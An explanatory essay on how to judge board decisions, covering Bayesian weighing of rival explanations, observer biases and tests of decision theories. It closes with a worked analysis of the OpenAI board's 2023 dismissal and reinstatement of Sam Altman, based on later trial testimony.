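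Evidence about process includes minutes, valuations and how the board treats disagreement. Erev and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two keys. One key won 70 percent of the time throughout. The other won 90 percent of the time for the first 60 rounds and 50 percent for the last 40. People who decided alone picked the better key 63 percent of the time before the change and 54 percent after it. Groups of three, which decided by majority and fined anyone who dissented, picked it 79 percent of the time before the change and 37 percent after it. If boards behave similarly, one that punishes dissent may do well for years and then respond badly when its market changes.

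Comparable decisions show whether an explanation holds generally. If the same board has sold four other divisions at close to their full value, a habit of using too high a discount rate is unlikely to explain a low price for the fifth. A change in incentives, such as a chief executive acquiring a larger stake in the company, can help to distinguish an agency problem from a bias.

The analyst should also judge the aim, the choice and its execution separately. Suppose the directors sold the division to pay for a football club that the chair supports. Shareholders could reasonably object to the aim even if the sale was the best way to achieve it. Suppose instead that the directors correctly expected profit to fall to 8 a year, so that selling at 90 gained the company 10. If they spoke to only one buyer and another would have paid 105, they were right to sell but executed the sale badly, and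 the company received 15 less than it could have.

### Putting numbers on the explanations

An analyst can combine the evidence by asking how probable it would be under each explanation. Suppose the analyst considers three:

- The board pursued its stated aim, shareholder value, using public information.
- It had a hidden aim or private information.
- It made an error.

Before hearing of the sale, the analyst gives these explanations probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, called priors. The analyst then estimates how likely a board of each kind would be to sell a profitable division on such terms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of explanation $H_i$ after seeing evidence $E$ is

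$$P(H_i \mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of such a sale | Prior × chance | Probability after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim, public information | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 13% |
| Hidden aim or private information | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 54% |
| Error | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 33% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.046. The sale is strong evidence against the first explanation but doesn't help choose between the other two, because it was equally likely under both. A hidden aim or private information ends up more probable only because it had the larger prior.

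The analyst now learns that the board never commissioned a valuation. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 for a board pursuing its stated aim, 0.2 for one with hidden reasons and 0.6 for one making an error. The probabilities of the three explanations become 4, 34 and 62 percent. Because the missing valuation is three times as likely under error as under hidden reasons, it triples the odds of error against hidden reasons, from 0.6 to 1.8.

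How the board responds to a correction could be even more informative. Suppose that, before the sale is complete, a shareholder publishes the calculation that the division is worth 120. A mistaken board might have a 40 percent chance of reconsidering, and a board with hidden reasons a 5 percent chance. If the board reconsiders, the odds favoring error over hidden reasons rise from 1.8 to about 14. If it goes ahead, they fall only to about 1.1, because many mistaken boards would go ahead too.

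### How much the answer depends on the inputs

All these figures are guesses, so the analyst should see what happens when they change. The table gives the probabilities after the analyst learns about the missing valuation:

| Change to the inputs | Stated aim | Hidden reasons | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Priors of 0.35 for hidden reasons and 0.05 for error | 6% | 66% | 28% |
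| A mistaken board has only a 0.03 chance of making such a sale | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Boards with hidden reasons skip the valuation half the time | 3% | 57% | 41% |
| A board pursuing its stated aim has a 0.05 chance of making such a sale | 18% | 29% | 53% |

Error is the most likely explanation in only two of the five rows. Sunk costs tend to make companies keep businesses too long, so they don't easily explain the sale in the third row. Someone who blames that sale on an error has to say which error would lead a board to sell too cheaply, and how common it is.

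The analyst can also bias the result without noticing, by choosing the hidden aim after seeing the decision. Suppose a board that urgently needs cash would have a 50 percent chance of making such a sale. If the analyst uses 0.50 instead of 0.10 as the chance that a board with hidden reasons would make the sale, the probability of hidden reasons after the sale rises from 54 to 86 percent. But the prior of 0.25 covers every hidden aim and every kind of private information, most of which would not lead to this sale. A theory that allows for any aim has to spread its probability over many possible decisions. If only a fifth of boards with hidden reasons urgently need cash and the rest would never sell, the correct average is 0.10.

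Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. Suppose the minutes also show that the directors discussed the sale for only ten minutes. If the analyst treats this as independent evidence with the same likelihoods as the missing valuation, the probability of error rises from 62 to 84 percent. But if boards that skip a valuation always have short discussions, the short discussion adds no information and the probability should stay at 62 percent.

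Records of comparable decisions are the best source of priors. The car dealers' error rate of about 20 percent comes from such records, but choosing a bonus contract is much simpler than selling a division.

### Errors that observers make

Observers can misjudge even good evidence. One risk is outcome bias, which Aiyer and colleagues found in ratings of a heart patient's decision. In the original research, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students also rated the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good.

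An analyst should still consider results. Suppose the packaging division's profit doubles under its new owner. If the chance of this was 20 percent in general, but only 10 percent if the directors had private information about its prospects, the probability of error rises from 62 to 74 percent, because the boom is evidence against private bad news. If the only plausible hidden reason was an urgent need for cash, the boom would have been equally likely under either explanation, so the probability of error should stay the same.

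Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning a result, how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events and estimate the chances of several outcomes. Those who had been told what supposedly happened rated that outcome as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Hindsight bias distorts a person's estimate of the odds, while outcome bias can affect even someone who knows the true odds. If the packaging division's largest customer leaves a year after the sale, an observer may decide that the directors must have seen it coming. Documents from before the sale are a better guide to what the directors could have foreseen, and someone who doesn't know the result can use them to estimate the odds.

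Jervis proposed that people see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see the final policy but not the bargaining, misunderstandings and disobeyed instructions behind it. They then construct a rational explanation, although they know that one would not fit their own policies. He notes that each side in a labour dispute may wrongly believe that the other is controlled by its headquarters. Similarly, an investor who sees a company sell a division, buy back shares and lose its finance chief in the same month may infer a plan, even though different people made each decision for unrelated reasons.

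Outsiders may also hear from only one part of an organisation. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly thought Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had spoken mostly to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so. An analyst who talks only to a chief executive can make the same mistake about a board.

Jervis offered these ideas as hypotheses and gave historical examples, but he didn't measure how often they hold. If he is right, observers will tend to overestimate the prior probability of a hidden plan, which could reverse the conclusion in the packaging case.

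### Which theories predict choices best?

Explanation is only one use of these theories, and researchers can test their predictions more directly. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles. They fitted each theory to about nine-tenths of the problems and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each theory correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose:

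| Theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with the best-fitting utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with the best-fitting functions | 82.3% |
| A mixture that uses different functions for different problems | 84.2% |
| A neural network with no theory built in | 84.8% |

Expected utility explained people's choices between pairs of gambles almost as well as prospect theory did. Many of the pairs probably contained one gamble that was better under both theories. Because the utility function was fitted to people's choices, the result doesn't show that they maximised their expected winnings.

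The largest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. An offer of 90 for the packaging division might look better beside an offer of 70 than alone. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a computer to search for formulas that fit 8,931 of these problems, and one reached 82.4 percent. The best-fitting formula keeps prospect theory's curved functions but bases the final choice on each gamble's advantages over the other.

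Prospect theory does less well in contests where researchers have to predict unpublished choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a contest with 210 problems for developing a model and 60 new ones for testing it. A model's score is the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7, and a model without machine learning came second with 22.7. The only entry without any behavioural theory scored 15.2 and finished sixteenth out of twenty.

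The top two entries built on a model called BEAST, which assumes that people favour the option with the higher average payoff but also try to avoid choices they are likely to regret. Unlike prospect theory, it allows for people who doubt the stated odds and rely on experience with similar problems. On problems where people received no feedback, BEAST scored about 15 and the best version of prospect theory about 7. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in later tests on two large datasets, a combination of BEAST and machine learning predicted better than neural networks and dozens of behavioural models.

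Prospect theory may fit choices better when researchers allow for differences between people. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which 14 percent of participants made choices statistically inconsistent with a standard version of the theory. That share fell to 1.4 percent when the model allowed each person a separate reference point.

The rational-actor assumption predicts decisions much less accurately when people also have to guess what others will do. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) studied 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. It scored theories on a scale from 0 percent for random guessing to 100 percent for a neural network. Nash equilibrium, in which every player responds perfectly to what the others actually do, scored 24 percent. A model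 of slightly cautious players who make some errors and think only one step ahead scored 82 percent. Letting the amount of error vary with the game raised this to about 96 percent, because people made worse choices in complicated games.

### From gambles to boards

A model that predicts well in one setting may fail in another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared how well expected utility, prospect theory and two flexible algorithms predict the certain sum that people value as much as a lottery. Within most groups of participants, the algorithms were slightly more accurate. The researchers then fitted each method to some groups, tested it on others, and divided its error by the lowest error any of the methods could achieve on the new group. The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02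 to 6.42 for one of the algorithms.

The algorithms predicted poorly mainly when the lotteries were new. When all the groups faced the same lotteries, every method transferred about equally well to new people. This matters for boards because a company's next major decision usually differs from its earlier ones. An algorithm trained on a thousand routine price changes may be a poor guide to how the same company will respond to a takeover bid.

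Differences between groups of people can matter too. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* that models trained on the choices of Peterson's online participants predicted laboratory choices less accurately, and vice versa. The online choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was clearly better. Random guessing and other noise accounted for more than half of the discrepancy. A model fitted to the online choices would therefore tend to underestimate how often attentive people choose the better option.

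Even very broad training doesn't ensure that a model will predict choices well in new situations. Centaur is a large language model trained on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Oh and Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. All fourteen predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

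In all these tests, individuals chose from a short list of options and usually knew the odds. A board has to find its options, estimate the odds and reconcile its directors' aims, so the 81 percent figure for expected utility doesn't show how often the theory would predict a board's choice. The results on strategic games are probably more relevant, because they agree with the evidence from Texas, where some electricity companies misjudged their rivals. The contests also suggest that a sensible way to forecast a board's decision is to start with the benchmark and adjust it for known habits and biases.

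Analysts can test whether such adjustments help by recording their forecasts. Suppose two analysts predict whether each of 20 boards will accept a takeover bid. One assumes that boards accept any bid well above the market price and gives each bid a 90 percent chance of acceptance. The other allows for directors who want to keep their seats and gives each bid 70 percent. If 14 boards accept, the average squared error is 0.25 for the first analyst and 0.21 for the second. The second analyst's forecasts were more accurate, but 20 bids are too few to rule out luck.

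## A worked case: the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. ChatGPT was a huge success, and the board gave only a vague reason for the dismissal, so outsiders spent the weekend speculating about the cause. Five days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

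The board's decision is unusually well documented. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, Altman and several of the people who had removed him testified about the dismissal.

### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over three deals. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. When the board dismissed Altman, it said that OpenAI was structured to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all humanity", as AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* reported. AGI is a hypothetical AI that matches human abilities in every subject.

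David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said they may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000, and OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI, but his description of the directors' duty is conventional and does not require expertise in AI.

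The board's decision should therefore be compared with the choice that best served the mission, not the one that made the company most valuable. Directors could still disagree about how much the company's commercial success mattered to the mission. Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the computing power behind its commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A director who agreed with Campbell could rationally take risks with the business that a director who agreed with Altman would refuse.

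In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Five days in November

Complaints about Altman had been building for over a year. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, objected to constant panic and changes of priority. She apparently gave it to Altman. In 2023 Sutskever took his own concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting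 executives against one another.

On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day in a press release, where they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). The directors also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company that afternoon.

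Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's possible return and a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. On Sunday they said they stood by their decision, and that night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. At about 2.30 on Monday morning Murati texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for him.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman and everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported his public statement on Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo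 stayed.

### How far to trust the witnesses

The trial did not settle whose account is right. On 18 May 2026 the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that it did not rule on the merits. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so even a verdict on the merits might not have decided whether Altman misled his board.

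An earlier review has a different weakness. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who commissioned it, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. He had refused to return unless the old board left and a new one came in that "would work with me", as he put it at the trial. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. The law firm they hired, WilmerHale, reported in March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary.

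Every witness also had interests to protect. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from his job. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats over a decision that many people thought disastrous. Murati had supplied evidence against Altman, then campaigned for his return, and now runs an AI company. Sutskever has a rival company too, but he holds a stake in OpenAI that he estimated at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

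Documents from the time, such as Murati's 2022 complaints and her text messages, are less exposed to this problem. So are admissions that make the speaker look worse, such as several by Sutskever.

### Was there a good reason to dismiss him?

Directors can't do their job if they can't believe their chief executive, however well the company is doing. On this account, the success of ChatGPT made the problem more urgent. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

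If this was the real reason, we would expect senior people to have complained before the dismissal and the directors to have given much the same explanation ever since. Both happened. The 2023 announcement was about candour. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial, she again described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

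Others supported parts of this account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it, though she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the company's safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

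Little evidence supports the suspicion of some outsiders in 2023 that the directors had more dramatic private information, perhaps about a dangerous discovery. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". The directors could still have been concerned about the mission, because a director can doubt a chief executive's word about safety checks without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

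The less flattering account is that a few people convinced one another too easily. If so, the directors would have relied on few sources and not looked for contrary evidence. The best source on this is the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He did not check the second-hand claims he passed on about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. His memo suggested people the board might talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the safety dispute, had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

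Four people testified against Altman's honesty, but their accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and Toner said that the concerns the two of them raised had advanced the board's own. Still, the directors had concerns before they received Sutskever's memo, and they had talked to Murati themselves.

Altman says there were misunderstandings and a breakdown in trust. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." If he is right, a proper hearing should have cleared up at least some of the complaints, but he never had one, so nobody can check this. According to Good Morning America, WilmerHale found that the board had acted "without a full inquiry" and without letting him respond, which makes his account harder to dismiss.

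WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means a reasonable board could have kept or dismissed him. The directors seem to have genuinely distrusted Altman, and their aim was lawful, but their evidence was weaker than its 52-page length suggests.

### Why so suddenly, and in secret?

The timing of the dismissal looks more calculated now than it did in 2023. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it wasn't feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after several directors left.

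That majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board and at one point supported the idea. Dismissing Altman required four of the six votes. If an ally of his had taken Toner's seat, the board would have split three to three. Directors who thought they had good grounds for dismissal therefore had reason to act quickly.

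The directors also had reason to keep quiet. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Directors who feared being outmanoeuvred would act as these did, keeping the group small, giving no warning and voting as soon as they had a majority.

By both Toner's account and Sutskever's, he approached her, and his seat was not in danger. If she had simply been defending her own seat, which would be an agency problem, one would expect her to have started the process. OpenAI's lawyer also asked about links between Toner and people connected with Anthropic. Sutskever said that merger talks with Anthropic took place on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal and ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and did not know which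 side had proposed it. If a merger had been the hidden aim, one would expect talks before the dismissal.

The other explanation for the timing is haste. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He was answering OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in making the old board look incompetent, but he was also criticising a process he had helped lead.

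A careful board that feared Altman would have skipped only the steps that might reveal its plan, whereas a hasty one might have skipped others too. Some of the people named in the memo might well have told Altman if a director had questioned them, so secrecy could explain why nobody did. But Sutskever cited the risk of discovery only to explain why he had kept the memo from Altman. When lawyers asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in it, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Strategy explains the month and the silence fairly well, but inexperience better explains the missing checks.

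### Why were the directors so unprepared?

The directors did not consult Microsoft or OpenAI's other large investors beforehand, and they had not secured the support of Murati, whom they were putting in charge. She pressed them for a fuller justification, and by Toner's account she did not want to serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her staff what she had told the board. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati explained her reluctance differently, saying that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her complaints and feared the company would blow up, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

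The need for secrecy can excuse some of this, since anyone the directors warned might have told Altman, but only until the announcement. A board that had kept quiet for strategic reasons should have had a detailed explanation for the staff, a plan for Microsoft and a committed successor ready for Friday afternoon, and there is little sign that this board had any of them.

A second rational account is that the directors were prepared to lose the company. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". That attitude would be absurd in a profit-maximising board, but it was at least possible in this one. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, though he was sure this was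 not such a case.

If the directors truly didn't mind losing the company, they had reason to hold out, but they gave way within days. Microsoft's offer may have changed their minds. If the staff left for Microsoft, they would continue much the same research under Altman, without a nonprofit board above them. A director willing to accept the end of OpenAI might still have preferred to have Altman back at OpenAI under new directors. None of the testimony from the four directors confirms this reasoning, however, and Sutskever said only that he had wanted to save the company.

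The simplest explanation is that the board misjudged the staff. A *Wall Street Journal* article reported that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. He denied that, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale likewise found that the board did not anticipate that its decision would destabilise the company.

This one mistake could account for both the secrecy and the lack of preparation. Suppose that replacing Altman successfully would be worth 20 to the mission, compared with keeping him, and that a failed attempt, after which he returned in a stronger position, would cost 30. If $p$ is the chance of success, dismissal is worth

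$$20p - 30(1-p) = 50p - 30$$

so it makes sense only if $p$ is above 0.6. The directors could also prepare first, for example by getting Murati's public commitment. Suppose this carried a 20 percent risk that Altman would find out and block the plan, at a cost of 10.

| | Staff are indifferent | Staff are loyal to Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the board acts at once | 90% | 40% |
| Value of acting at once | 15 | −10 |
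| Chance of success after preparing, if nothing leaks | 95% | 80% |
| Value of preparing first | 12 | 6 |

Directors who believed that the staff were indifferent would be right to act at once. If the staff were loyal, acting at once would be worse than doing nothing, and preparing first would be worth the risk. If the risk of a leak were 50 percent, however, preparing would be worth 0, the same as leaving Altman in place. These numbers are invented, but they show how a board could choose sensibly given its beliefs and still fail badly because one of those beliefs was wrong.

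The directors seem to have done little to check whether their belief was reasonable, although hindsight makes a revolt by 750 people look more predictable than it was. Sutskever saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. But Sutskever worked at OpenAI and also misjudged his colleagues, so distance from the staff can't be the whole explanation.

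Microsoft's response was easier to foresee. It had invested $13 billion and held a licence to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella testified that he wanted to protect the investment. He denied demanding Altman's return and said that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire the staff if necessary. Preparing to hire them was an obvious precaution for a company in that position. The offer also made the employees' threat to resign much less risky to carry out, because they would be moving with hundreds of colleagues to guaranteed jobs rather than resigning alone. The directors would have done better to assume that Microsoft and the staff would act rationally.

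Sutskever's mention at the trial of a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football, should not be used as evidence here because accounts differ on what he meant. According to Wang's report, he was describing the dismissal, which would suggest that he had known it was a long shot, but according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he was explaining why he changed sides.

### What an observer would have got wrong

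Suppose an observer had tried to predict the board's behaviour that November from one of two simple assumptions:

| Question | If the board maximises profit | If the board is irrational | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it dismiss the head of a very successful company? | No, unless there is a financial scandal | Perhaps, on impulse | Yes, a year after Sutskever first considered it |
| Will it consult Microsoft first? | Yes | Unclear | No |
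| What will it do when the staff rebel? | Take Altman back at once | Refuse to admit a mistake | Held out over the weekend, then gave way |
| Will its explanation last? | Only if money was involved | No, it will keep changing | The directors still talk about candour |

The assumption that the board was maximising profit fails mainly because the board had a different aim. An observer who relied on it would have looked for hidden losses or fraud, and expected the board to reverse the dismissal by Saturday, the day after it was announced. Instead, the directors appointed a second interim chief executive and talked to a competitor about a merger.

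The assumption of irrationality fits the board's poor preparation but not the long wait for a majority or the later reversal. People who feel responsible for a failing decision often commit themselves further, as Staw's students did, and the board's defiant statement on Sunday looked like the start of that. But two or three days later the directors had accepted a settlement under which three of them lost their seats. "Irrational" is also too vague to answer the question about Microsoft. An observer would have had to assume a particular error, such as a habit of underestimating other people's reactions.

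On the Friday evening, the board's announcement was probably the best available clue to its reasons. WilmerHale later concluded that the announcement had accurately described the board's decision and the reasons for it, though many people had treated the phrase about candour as a cover for something else.
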